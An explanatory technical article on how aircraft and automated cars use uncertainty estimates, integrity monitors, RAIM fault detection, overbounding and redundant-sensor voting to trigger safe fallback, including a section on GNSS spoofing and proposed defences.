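# Using uncertainty estimates to trigger safe fallback in aircraft and road vehicles

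## How a machine can act on its own uncertainty

Automated vehicles steer using estimates of where they are, how fast they are moving and what lies ahead. Some also compute how wrong those estimates could be, and change their behaviour when the possible error gets too large. Engineers call the number or region that expresses this possible error an uncertainty estimate, and what the vehicle does once it stops relying on its normal mode a fallback. For example, an airliner's satellite receiver can withdraw its descent guidance because the possible error in its position is too large, even while the aircraft is exactly on course. A driverless car can slow down because its cameras can't reliably distinguish a shadow from a kerb.

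Aviation has used uncertainty estimates to trigger safe fallback for decades, mostly with instruments whose errors engineers can describe in equations. Road vehicles and some newer aircraft systems also depend on learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is still an open question how much of the older practice applies to learned components.

### The loop

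A machine that acts on its own uncertainty needs an estimate, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, a limit, a monitor that compares the uncertainty with the limit, and a response. An aircraft descending through cloud on an LPV approach ("localizer performance with vertical guidance") uses all five. Its receiver combines GPS with corrections from a US network called the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration's fact sheet *Wide Area Augmentation System* (2025) gives 200 feet as the lowest minimum for such an approach. At the minimum, the crew must have the runway or its lights in view, or climb away. Until then, the aircraft depends on the position estimate.

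Now some invented numbers. The receiver computes that its vertical error is at most 15 metres, and the approach can tolerate 40. Then the satellite geometry deteriorates and the bound grows by half a metre every second. After 50 seconds it reaches the limit, the monitor raises a warning and the response begins. The actual error at that moment may be two metres. The crew gives up the guidance because nobody can any longer rule out an error of 40 metres, which is reason enough when the ground is close and invisible. (In real receivers the bound is a "protection level", which holds with a stated, very high probability.)

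The FAA's *Guidance for Localizer Performance with Vertical Guidance* (2011) defines integrity as a measure of the trust one can place in the information a system provides, including its ability to give timely and valid warnings. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that monitors should trigger before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. For example, if the warning, the crew's reaction and the engines' response together take six seconds, and the error bound grows by three metres in that time, the monitor has to trigger at 37 metres to stay within a 40-metre limit.

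One can write the decision step as a formula, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does. Let $n_t$ be the command that the normal planner proposes at time $t$, $s_t$ the fallback command, and $A$ the set of admissible commands. The command $c_t$ that the vehicle carries out is then

$$c_t = \begin{cases} n_t & \text{if } n_t \in A, \\ s_t & \text{if } n_t \notin A. \end{cases}$$

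During the approach, "keep following the glide path" stays in the admissible set only while the error bound is below the limit. Most of the engineering difficulty is in defining that set and finding an $s_t$ that is actually safe.

### Three kinds of response

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and vehicles, lists four possible fallbacks: degraded modes, restricted regions of operation, requests for human help and conservative control policies.

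The mildest response is to continue with wider margins. A Garmin aircraft receiver does this, according to a copy of its manual on ManualsOnline. Sixty seconds before the final approach fix, where the last descent begins, the unit checks its position integrity against a horizontal and a vertical alarm limit. If the check fails but the horizontal position is still good enough for a less precise approach, the unit flags the vertical guidance and prompts the pilot to use the minimums for lateral guidance alone. These are usually higher, so the aircraft stays further from the ground until the crew can see. A car can widen its margins by slowing down or leaving a longer gap.

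A system can also defer by handing the decision to a person or to another controller, such as a simpler program that engineers trust more than the normal one. On the approach, the crew might switch to ground-based radio guidance if the runway has it.

The last option is to enter a state of minimal risk. A car usually does this by stopping, and the road-vehicle term for the resulting state is "minimal risk condition". An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its nearest equivalent is the missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs to a safe height. The Garmin unit prompts a missed approach when the position fails to meet even the looser horizontal limit.

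The right response depends on timing and the type of operation. Garmin's *Loss of SBAS*, a manual page on losing the correction signal (SBAS is the generic name for systems like WAAS), lists approaches that continue, others for which the pilot must acknowledge a downgrade, and others that the pilot must abort. Road-vehicle terminology is narrower. The glossary of standards terms on standardland.cz defines *fallback* as a person taking over the driving or the automated system reaching a minimal risk condition. Either a system failure or a violation of the operational design domain, the conditions for which the system is meant, can trigger it. Under this definition, wider margins do not count as fallback, and rising uncertainty can cause fallback only if it qualifies as one of the two triggers.

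### What remains after a failure

How a machine can respond depends on what its equipment can still do after a part breaks. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a state where the loss does no harm, like a lift whose brakes clamp when the power fails. This only works if the system can reach such a state quickly, which an aircraft thirty feet above a runway in fog cannot do.

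For landings in very low visibility, the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) therefore defines two other designs. A fail-passive system causes no significant deviation in flight path or attitude when it fails, but it may be unable to continue, and the crew then normally has to fly a missed approach. A fail-operational system can lose any single component and still complete the approach and touchdown. The FAA may accept an arrangement of three autopilots, so that after one fails the other two can still check each other.

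The minimum visibility for landing depends on whether the system is fail-passive or fail-operational. With a fail-passive landing system, the crew typically decides whether to land at a height of 50 feet or more, and needs a visual range of at least 600 feet where the aircraft will touch down. According to the FAA, this is the minimum visibility in which a pilot at 50 feet can verify that the aircraft will land in the right place. If the landing system and the system that steers the aircraft along the runway afterwards are both fail-operational, the minimum visual range drops to 300 feet, and the crew does not need to see the runway before touching down.

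Even a fail-operational system does not always continue a landing after a failure. The operator sets an "alert height" at or below 200 feet. If a redundant part fails above it, the crew must go around, although the remaining parts could probably land the aircraft. The failure leaves the system without a spare, and there is still time to avoid depending on it. A post titled *ALERT HEIGHT* on the pilots' forum PPRuNe quotes the European certification rule that once a first failure has removed the fail-operational capability, the system must behave as a fail-passive one. If the part fails below the alert height, the landing can go on, because a go-around so close to the ground has dangers of its own and the landing needs only a few more seconds.

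### Noise, ignorance and faults

An estimate can be wrong for different reasons, and more data helps with only some of them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case for BMW's first system that lets the driver look away, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper calls uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness that more data can't remove, such as whether a pedestrian steps into the lane. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The paper's example is wheel diameter, which the car needs to measure its speed. The car's estimate of the diameter is rough just after starting and improves as measurements accumulate.

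A single failure probability often reflects both chance and uncertainty about the failure rate. Suppose a sensor has missed no pedestrians in 1,000 test encounters. Whether it misses the next one is a matter of chance, but its failure rate is also uncertain. Werling and colleagues assign this sensor a failure probability of 1/1002, and a sensor with two misses 3/1002. Both values come from the formula $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for $k$ misses in $n$ encounters, which gives the average failure rate given the test results if every rate was equally plausible beforehand. Further testing narrows the range of plausible rates but doesn't change the sensor's actual rate.

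The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less sharp than their definitions suggest. Braking distances on wet roads look random until the car measures the depth of the water. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce supposedly irreducible noise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says the division also depends on the choice of model, since a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

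Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the other half of the definition, that more data removes ignorance. The counterexample uses a hidden fair coin flip $J$ and two regions of input. All the training data lie in region 0, where the labels are coin flips independent of $J$. In region 1 the label equals $J$. Someone predicting a label in region 1 therefore has no information about it, and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between $J$ and the label, is $\log 2$ (one bit). It stays at $\log 2$ even after a million samples from region 0, but a single sample from region 1 reduces it to zero.

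Young also covers the case in which a small fraction $\eta$ of the data comes from region 1 and the labels there are somewhat noisy. The uncertainty stays above a quarter of its starting value while $n\eta \leq 1/2$, where $n$ is the number of samples. For a car, region 1 could be black ice. If black ice appears in one recorded kilometre in a million, the system learns almost nothing about it from the first few hundred thousand kilometres, however useful they are for learning about everything else.

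Werling and colleagues think the distinction between random scatter and ignorance is not crucial, because probability theory can combine both into a single risk figure. That seems right for a calculation made before the car goes on sale. While the car is moving, however, the two call for different responses. A wider margin covers random scatter, whereas slowing down for a second look may remove some ignorance if it provides the missing information.

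A fault is an error that does not fit the normal noise model. For example, a broken satellite clock might shift the computed position by 60 metres while a bound derived from ordinary noise is still 15 metres. The bound is calculated correctly, but it wrongly assumes that ordinary noise is the only source of error. Faults can occur at random, which is why Werling and colleagues class a brake failure as aleatoric. But once a fault is present, the error lies outside the spread that the uncertainty estimate assumes.

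A neural network used for perception can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in it is broken, so a monitor that checks only for malfunctions will not detect the miss. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with at most one metre of error along the road. No current perception system meets this requirement with certainty, and intensive testing will always reveal violations. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions, relies on developers resolving every error they identify, which is not feasible here. A second standard, ISO 21448, classifies such shortfalls separately as "functional insufficiencies".

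### Watching the machine and watching the estimate

Some monitors, such as an alarm for flying too far below the glide path, check the state of the machine. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* predicts where the planned command would take the vehicle over a short horizon. It rejects the command if any predicted state is unsafe or would make the rest of the mission impossible. Other monitors check whether an estimate can be trusted. The one in the approach example uses a bound on how far off the position estimate could be, regardless of where the aircraft is.

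If a state monitor receives a position that is 60 metres wrong, it may report a perfect approach. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) addresses a version of this problem, in which the safety conditions concern distances and speeds but the monitor must infer these from camera images alone. Its assessment of the state therefore has to include the uncertainty of that inference.

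A trust monitor can miss a dangerous mistake when the planner's scores show little uncertainty. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors for an automated driving system in two dangerous encounters. One of them checks for uncertainty in the planner's scores for its candidate paths. This monitor never triggered when animals crossed the road. It did give a warning when a pedestrian stood in the lane, but the warning was too brief to cause an intervention, and the vehicle hit the pedestrian. Three systems that checked the vehicle's motion or its distance to obstacles avoided that collision, though two of them failed with the animals. The encounters were chosen to illustrate the paper's own system, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

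### Setting the threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold. Moving it to reduce false alarms (triggers when nothing is wrong) increases missed detections (faults without a trigger), and vice versa. In an invented example, 100 out of a million approaches have a fault. The monitor reads a signal that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 on healthy approaches and 4 on faulty ones.

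| Threshold | False alarms | Faults caught | Faults missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,748 | 98 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 84 | 16 | 6% |
| 4 | 32 | 50 | 50 | 61% |

At a threshold of 3 the monitor looks good by ordinary standards. It catches 84% of the faults and gives a false alarm on about one healthy approach in 740. Yet only about one alarm in 17 is real, because healthy approaches outnumber faulty ones by almost ten thousand to one. With $p$ for the share of approaches that have a fault, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

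$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

If one approach in a hundred had a fault, the same monitor at the same threshold would be right in 86% of its alarms. The high share of false alarms is therefore mostly due to how rare the fault is. In the table, real alarms outnumber false ones only at the threshold in the bottom row, where the monitor misses half the faults.

Smoke detectors in the cargo holds of US-registered aircraft gave about 200 false alarms for every real one during the last five years covered by *Aircraft Cargo Compartment Smoke Detector Alarm Incidents on U.S.-Registered Aircraft, 1974-1999* (Blake, 2000). The ratio is approximate because the databases are incomplete. Most reports gave no cause, but Cleary and Donnelly, in a study for the US standards institute NIST, mention condensed water vapour and other aerosols as likely causes. In many of these cases, the detector presumably responded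 to particles, as it was designed to.

False alarms of this kind cost money and somewhat reduce safety. The usual procedure after a cargo alarm is to land at the nearest suitable airport. Blake cites estimates of $30,000 per diversion for a narrow-body aircraft and $50,000 for a wide-body, and notes that the unfamiliar airport may have shorter runways or weaker fire services. He also warns that crews who lose confidence in the detector may react late to a real fire. The table omits this last risk because it assumes that somebody acts on every alarm.

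Designers often try to improve this trade-off by requiring a warning to persist. If a monitor with a threshold of 2 had to trigger on three readings in a row, and the readings were independent, false alarms would fall from 22,748 to about 12, and the monitor would still catch 93 faults in 100. The true gain is smaller because real readings a fraction of a second apart are seldom independent. The same glare or faulty satellite affects all of them. Requiring several readings also delays the warning, and a single dip in the signal restarts the count. The uncertainty monitor in the *AutoAgent0* comparison had to trigger on three consecutive updates, which never happened in the encounter with the pedestrian.

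## Error bounds in satellite navigation

A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and converts each delay into a distance. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, which makes every distance too long or too short by the same amount, so engineers call these distances pseudoranges. The receiver has to solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

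Some satellites affect the computed position more than others. According to *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011), an entry in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's online reference on satellite navigation, a one-metre error in one pseudorange might shift the position by two metres, while the same error in another might shift it by only half a metre. A bound on the position error therefore depends on where the satellites are as well as how good their signals are.

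WAAS and similar systems guarantee that a pilot will learn of a large GPS error in time, which GPS alone does not. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* describes 38 WAAS reference stations with antennas at precisely surveyed positions. Master stations use measurements from these stations to compute corrections for each satellite and bounds on how wrong the corrections could be. Aircraft receive both by satellite. One processor computes the corrections, and a separate safety processor determines how far users can trust them. A final monitor checks at every reference station that the bounds cover the position error. If they don't, it can enlarge them or mark a satellite as unusable.

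### Requirements and the alert limit

Aviation judges a navigation system by its accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) notes that accuracy requirements usually limit the error at the 95th percentile, while integrity requirements cover much rarer errors, at percentiles between 99.999 and 99.9999999. Integrity also includes a time to alert, the longest delay allowed between the start of a dangerous error and the warning.

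Navipedia also lists the performance of EGNOS, the European counterpart of WAAS, for approaches down to 200 feet:

| Property | Meaning | EGNOS figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error that 95% of positions stay within | 3 m sideways, 4 m vertically |
| Integrity risk | Chance of a dangerous error without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to alert | Longest delay before the warning | under 6 seconds |
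| Continuity risk | Chance that the service stops unexpectedly during use | under 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, in the core area |
| Availability | Share of time in which the service is usable | 99% over most of the European landmass |

An airliner on a three-degree glide path at 140 knots descends about 23 metres in six seconds.

The alert limit is the largest position error allowed for an operation. FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 89* gives a horizontal limit of 40 metres for LPV approaches. The vertical limit is 50 metres for ordinary LPV and 35 metres for LPV down to 200 feet. Because the receiver can't calculate its actual error without knowing its true position, it compares these limits with the protection level, a bound that the error exceeds only with a stated, very small probability. EGNOS defines the horizontal protection level as the radius of a circle and the vertical one as half the length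 of a vertical line, each centred on the true position.

The rule is that a position may be used only while the protection level is below the alert limit:

$$\text{VPL} < \text{VAL} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{HPL} < \text{HAL},$$

where PL stands for protection level, AL for alert limit, and V and H for vertical and horizontal.

The literature defines integrity risk in two ways. Navipedia's *Integrity* defines it as the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit. *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, by Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, defines it as the probability that the true position stays outside the protection level for longer than the permitted time. The time to alert of systems like WAAS follows the second definition, since it starts when the error exceeds the protection level, according to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*. As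 long as the protection level does not exceed the alert limit, any error beyond the alert limit is also beyond the protection level, so a small probability of exceeding the protection level guarantees a small probability of exceeding the alert limit.

The true error would almost never exceed a very large protection level, but such a level would also make most approaches unavailable. Walter, Enge and Hansen describe this conflict in *A Proposed Integrity Equation for WAAS MOPS*. They want approaches to be available more than 99.9% of the time, but the integrity requirement applies to each aircraft individually, so an aircraft with an unfavourable set of satellites needs a valid bound however safe the average aircraft is.

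### The bound without faults

The receiver starts from a rough guess of its position and looks for a correction. Let $y$ be the list of differences between measured and predicted pseudoranges, $x$ the correction to the position and clock, $G$ a matrix of the directions to the satellites, and $\varepsilon$ the measurement errors. Then, approximately,

$$y = Gx + \varepsilon.$$

With more than four satellites, no $x$ fits every measurement exactly. Walter and colleagues use weighted least squares, which gives noisier measurements less influence. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error for satellite $i$, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix with the weights $1/\sigma_i^2$, the solution is

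$$\hat{x} = (G^TWG)^{-1}G^TW\,y.$$

The diagonal elements of the matrix $(G^TWG)^{-1}$ are the variances of the result. The third is the variance of the vertical coordinate, and its square root is the vertical standard deviation $\sigma_V$.

If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, so is the vertical error $e$. The probability that it lies more than $K$ standard deviations from zero, in either direction, is

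$$P(|e| > K\sigma_V) = \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function. Setting this probability equal to the permitted risk and solving for $K$ gives the protection level:

$$\text{VPL} = K\sigma_V, \qquad K = \sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erfc}^{-1}(\text{risk}).$$

Suppose half of the permitted risk of 2 in 10 million goes to the vertical direction. For 1 in 10 million, Walter and colleagues give $K = 5.327$. A standard deviation of 5 metres then gives a protection level of 26.6 metres, below the 35-metre limit. A standard deviation of 7 metres gives 37.3 metres, so the approach to 200 feet is not allowed. The decision changes at a standard deviation of just under 6.6 metres.

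If the crew learns of the 37.3-metre protection level before the descent, they can plan an LPV approach with a higher minimum and a vertical limit of 50 metres. If the protection level exceeds the limit during the final descent, the autopilot no longer has a valid glide path to follow, and the crew falls back on lateral guidance or a missed approach.

The formula for $\sigma_V$ uses the satellite directions and the assumed noise but none of the actual measurements, so the bound can be predicted before a flight. Accurate positions are therefore not evidence that the bound is correct. If every assumed $\sigma_i$ were half its true value, the receiver would compute the same position, because the position depends only on the relative weights, but the protection level would be half as large as it should be.

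### Overbounding

The multiplier $K$ is 2.576 for a risk of 1 in 100 and only about twice that for 1 in 10 million, because the normal distribution assigns almost no probability to very large errors. Real pseudorange errors are generally not normal, and Trilles and colleagues note that the difference is greatest in the tails, where the protection level matters.

Engineers therefore replace the real distribution with a more pessimistic normal one, called an overbound. Let $F_X(x)$ be the probability that the real error is at most $x$, and $F_O(x)$ the same for the replacement. The replacement is an overbound if

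$$F_O(x) \geq F_X(x) \ \text{ for } x < 0, \qquad F_O(x) \leq F_X(x) \ \text{ for } x \geq 0.$$

In words, errors beyond any given size, in either direction, must be at least as likely under the replacement as in reality.

Checking a normal distribution against the actual errors only at the error size exceeded once in 10 million cases is not enough when errors combine. For example, an error that is always either +5.3 or −5.3 metres, with equal probability, never exceeds 5.327 metres, so a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre passes the check. When two such independent errors are added, they have the same sign half the time and the total is 10.6 metres in either direction. Combining the two normal distributions gives a bound of only $5.327 \times \sqrt{2} = 7.5$ metres, so a bound meant to fail once in 10 million cases fails half the time.

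Trilles and colleagues prove that the full condition still holds when errors are added, provided the real errors and their replacements are independent, symmetric and have a single peak at zero. Overbounding each satellite's error is then enough to bound the position error. Walter and colleagues reject, for most situations, the alternative of adding up the individual bounds as if all errors were at their worst together, because that approach would almost never be available.

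Real errors also have small biases that nobody can measure and remove. Paired overbounding accounts for them by using two normal distributions, one shifted left and one right, and adding the possible bias to the protection level. The method doesn't require the real distribution to be symmetric.

The tails of the error distribution are the hardest part to check. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 10 million trials, one needs about 30 million independent trials with no occurrences. A station that produced one independent sample every 150 seconds would take more than 140 years to collect that many. Engineers can instead leave the shape of the far tail unspecified and assign the tail a probability, but Trilles and colleagues show that the combined tail probability of all error sources must then stay below the integrity risk, or the protection level is infinite.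 They add that engineers rarely use this method because that condition is so hard to verify, and often assume instead that the overbound holds for errors of any size.

So even in satellite navigation, the very small probabilities rest partly on an assumption about events that nobody has observed often enough to count. The assumption has physical support, because the error sources are well studied and, as Walter and colleagues point out, the combined error from many sources tends to be close to normally distributed.

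### Checking satellites against each other

An overbound covers only ordinary errors. A receiver can detect faults with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which compares measurements from redundant satellites. In *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, Joerger and Pervan (2016) note that a receiver needs four satellites from one constellation to compute a position, five to detect a faulty satellite and six to exclude it.

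Let $z$ be the measurements after dividing each by its standard deviation, and $H$ the matrix of directions scaled in the same way. The receiver first computes its best-fitting position. It then subtracts the measurements that this position predicts from the real ones, which leaves the residuals

$$r = \left(I - H(H^TH)^{-1}H^T\right)z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The test statistic is the sum of their squares, $q^2 = r^Tr$. Without a fault it follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of such variables is the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The designer chooses a threshold that noise alone will exceed only with the permitted probability of a false alarm.

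Joerger and Pervan illustrate the test with one unknown and three measurements. In this version of their example, which uses invented numbers, three instruments measure a true distance of 10 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. They read 10.2, 9.7 and 10.1 metres. The best estimate is the average, 10.0, and the residuals are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, the threshold for $q^2$ is 23.0. The table shows what happens when a fault adds an error to the third reading.

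| Added error | Estimate | $q^2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10.0 m | 0.1 | passes |
| 5 m | 11.7 m | 17.8 | passes despite the fault |
| 6 m | 12.0 m | 25.3 | fault detected, culprit unclear |
| 8 m | 12.7 m | 44.4 | fault detected, culprit clear |

After detecting a fault, the receiver leaves out one reading at a time and repeats the test on the rest. With two readings left, the threshold is 19.5. When the added error is 8 metres, the test passes only if the third reading is left out. When the added error is 6 metres, the test also passes if the second reading is left out, with a $q^2$ of 17.4. A receiver that excluded the second reading would estimate 13.2 metres, which is further from the truth than its estimate before the exclusion.

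Joerger and Pervan treat fault exclusion as a trade-off. Removing the satellite identified as faulty lets the aircraft continue an approach that any detected fault would otherwise interrupt, but the receiver sometimes removes the wrong satellite, which increases the integrity risk. The problem grows with the number of satellites in view, which for a receiver in Chicago is 25 to 35 with four constellations, compared with five to ten with one. The additional signals improve the fault test but also make it more likely that at least one satellite is faulty.

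Some receivers use solution separation instead of residuals. They compute one position from all satellites and others from subsets, and raise an alarm if the positions are too far apart. Both approaches need a model of ordinary errors to set their thresholds. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) describes a detector for cases in which large errors are more common than the normal distribution predicts. The detector leaves out one measurement at a time, predicts it from the others and examines the difference.

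### Faults that escape the test

A fault of 5 metres passed the test in the example, so the protection level has to allow for faults that the receiver doesn't detect. Joerger and Pervan write the requirement as a sum over all the faults that the receiver monitors:

$$\sum_i P(|e| > \ell \text{ and } q < T \mid H_i)\,P(H_i) \;\leq\; \text{permitted risk} - P_{\text{rare}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the alert limit, $T$ the threshold for $q$, and $H_i$ the hypothesis that fault $i$ is present ($H_0$ means no fault). $P_{\text{rare}}$ is the probability of faults so rare that the receiver doesn't monitor them. If each of ten satellites has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault, and the test misses one dangerous fault in a thousand, the risk from missed faults is 1 in 10 million.

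Classic RAIM assumes at most one faulty satellite and finds the worst one. Each satellite has a slope, the position error that its fault causes divided by the amount that the fault adds to the test statistic. A high slope is dangerous because the position can move a long way before the test reacts. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the satellite with the highest slope and find the position error at which its fault just reaches the threshold. In the example, all three instruments have a slope of 0.41 and the threshold for $q$ is 4.8, so the error is 2.0 metres.
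2. Increase the fault until the test misses it only as often as permitted. A fault exactly at the threshold escapes about half the time, because noise can push the statistic down as easily as up. For one miss in a thousand, the position error rises to about 3.2 metres.
3. Add a margin for ordinary noise. The average of three readings has a standard deviation of 0.58 metres, and multiplying by 5.327 gives 3.1 metres.

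The protection level is then 6.3 metres, about twice the bound without faults.

Advanced RAIM, a proposed successor, extends this to several constellations and simultaneous faults. *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023) lists the algorithm's inputs, including the probability that a single satellite is faulty and the probability that one cause affects several satellites in a constellation. Satellites can broadcast updated values of both. The algorithm's protection level does not depend on knowing whether an undetected fault is present, which satellites it affects or how large the resulting errors are. Six groups programmed the reference algorithm independently and compared their results to find mistakes and ambiguities.

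### The integrity diagram

At a surveyed ground station the true position is known, so engineers can check whether the protection level really covered the error. They plot each measurement as a point in what they call a Stanford diagram, with the actual error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal are covered. For a vertical alert limit of 35 metres, some possible points are:

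| Actual error | Protection level | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 20 m | available and safe |
| 3 m | 40 m | unavailable |
| 25 m | 20 m | misleading |
| 50 m | 20 m | hazardously misleading |

The third point did no harm because the aircraft could tolerate 25 metres of error. It still counts as an integrity event because the error was larger than the bound, which should almost never happen.

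Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, point out that an ordinary integrity diagram can be too reassuring. It normally uses all satellites in view, so good measurements can hide a satellite whose error exceeds its bound. An aircraft that has lost some of the good satellites would not have this protection. They therefore computed the position for every combination of four or more satellites at every second, which gave more than 17 million combinations for one day at one station. An EGNOS test system, not approved for safety use, had looked excellent in the ordinary diagram, with 99.99% availability. When all combinations were included, the operational EGNOS signal performed better than the test system. Its protection levels covered the vertical error in every combination, at every monitored station, for more than three months.

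### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming masks the satellite signals with radio noise. As the receiver loses satellites, the geometry of those remaining worsens and the protection level rises. Eventually the protection level exceeds the alert limit, or the receiver can no longer compute a position. The rule works as intended in either case, although the crew can no longer fly the satellite-guided approach.

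Spoofing replaces genuine signals with false ones and can defeat the residual test completely. Suppose an attacker changes all the pseudoranges to match a position that differs from the true one by $\delta$. In the notation above, this adds $H\delta$ to the measurements. The residuals do not change, because

$$\left(I - H(H^TH)^{-1}H^T\right)H\delta = H\delta - H\delta = 0.$$

In the example with three instruments, adding 8 metres to every reading moves the estimate from 10 to 18 metres and leaves $q^2$ at 0.1. The test easily detected an 8-metre error in one reading, but it can't detect the same error in all three because it only measures whether the readings agree. More satellites don't help if the attacker controls them all. The test has the same limitation when engineers apply it to runway features in camera images.

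RAIM's assumption about independent faults is well supported as long as nobody interferes with the signals. Todd Walter, Rebecca Wang and colleagues at Stanford reviewed GPS data from 2008 to 2025 in *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* (Inside GNSS, 2026). They found nine satellite faults, no two at the same time. The largest error, in June 2012, was 448 metres. These data can't be used to estimate how often an attacker will falsify several signals together.

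The article is mainly about an easier attack, in which someone forges the correction messages of a system like WAAS. The attacker needs to imitate only one signal and doesn't have to overpower the genuine ones. The false corrections can shift the calculated position without changing the measured speed or acceleration, so comparing those measurements with readings from other sensors won't reveal the attack.

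The message format permits very large corrections and dates from when the US government deliberately degraded GPS signals. An attacker who forges these messages can create pseudorange errors of about 650 metres on the older L1 frequency and 250 metres on the newer L5. The attacker also chooses which satellites the receiver uses and how much weight each gets, which can multiply the errors by up to 50 on L1 and 25 on L5 and put the position off by as much as 32 kilometres on L1 or 6 kilometres on L5. The forged messages also contain the error bounds from which the receiver computes its protection level. The simulation behind these figures considered only satellite combinations that could meet alert limits of 50 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, so a receiver could be kilometres off and still permit an approach.

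Walter and colleagues propose a check in that article. Genuine GPS errors are small, and large errors on two satellites at once are extremely unlikely. If two or more corrections are far larger than the expected uncertainty, the receiver should stop using that source of corrections. It should also exclude any single GPS satellite that fails the same test and has a correction above 30 metres. False alarms should be rare, since on a typical day in May 2025 the second-largest WAAS correction stayed below 1.3 on a scale where the alarm threshold is 4.42.

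With this check, forged corrections could still cause position errors of 300 to 1,500 metres on L1 and 150 to 750 metres on L5. These errors are much smaller than 32 kilometres, but still many times the alert limit. The figures leave out false corrections for the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the atmosphere that delays the signals, and for Europe's Galileo satellites. A receiver with more computing power could limit the error further by comparing its corrected position with one from advanced RAIM, which doesn't use the corrections. But if the attacker has also forged the satellite signals, both positions could be wrong in the same way.

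The official response is under way but slow. The FAA supported the Stanford work, and the standards bodies are changing the receiver specifications to prevent an even larger error, which an attacker could cause by making a correction's rate of change apply over several hours. Engineers are also developing cryptographic signatures that would let a receiver verify who sent a correction. As of 2026, Walter and colleagues expected standardisation and deployment to take several more years.

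## Disagreement between redundant sensors

If several sensors measure the same quantity, a monitor can compare their readings directly. Suppose two airspeed sensors on one aircraft read 270 and 210 knots. Whatever the true speed is, at least one reading is wrong by 30 knots or more, because no speed lies closer than that to both. For readings $a$ and $b$ and any true value $x$,

$$\max(|a-x|,\ |b-x|) \;\geq\; \frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

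The difference between two redundant sensors' readings gives a lower limit on the larger of their errors. This limit holds however often the sensors fail and however their errors are distributed, so it needs no probability model. Unlike a protection level, it does not give an upper limit on the error. If both sensors read 270, the lower limit is zero, even if both are wrong.

Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is faulty, but not which one. As with RAIM, the monitor needs a tolerance for the sensors' normal scatter.

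With three sensors, the system can use the middle reading, or median. If two healthy sensors read 268 and 271 knots and a faulty one reads 60, the median is 268, while the average is about 200. A single faulty sensor cannot push the median outside the range of the two healthy readings, however large its error. For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is a two-out-of-three vote, because the median exceeds a limit exactly when at least two of the three readings do.

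### Voting in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries use such votes to decide when to shut down. Suppose a safety system closes a reactor's feed valve when the pressure gets too high. A sensor stuck at a low reading leaves the valve open during a real overpressure. Engineers call this a dangerous failure. A sensor that reads too high shuts down a plant that is running normally. Needless shutdowns reduce production, and restarting a plant is itself hazardous.

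The table assumes that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing an overpressure and a 1% chance per year of a false high reading, that sensors fail independently, and that false readings last long enough to overlap.

| Votes needed to shut down | Missed, per 10,000 overpressures | Needless shutdowns, per 10,000 plant-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 199 |
| 2 of 2 | 199 | 1 |
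| 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding a second sensor reduces either missed shutdowns or false shutdowns, depending on whether one vote or two are required, and makes the other about twice as likely. A third sensor reduces both when any two votes trigger a shutdown, which is why two-out-of-three voting is so common. When one of the three sensors reports its own failure, the designer again has to choose which error to reduce. If the system counts the failed sensor as a vote to shut down, one more vote is enough, as in one-out-of-two voting. If the system ignores it, both remaining sensors must agree.

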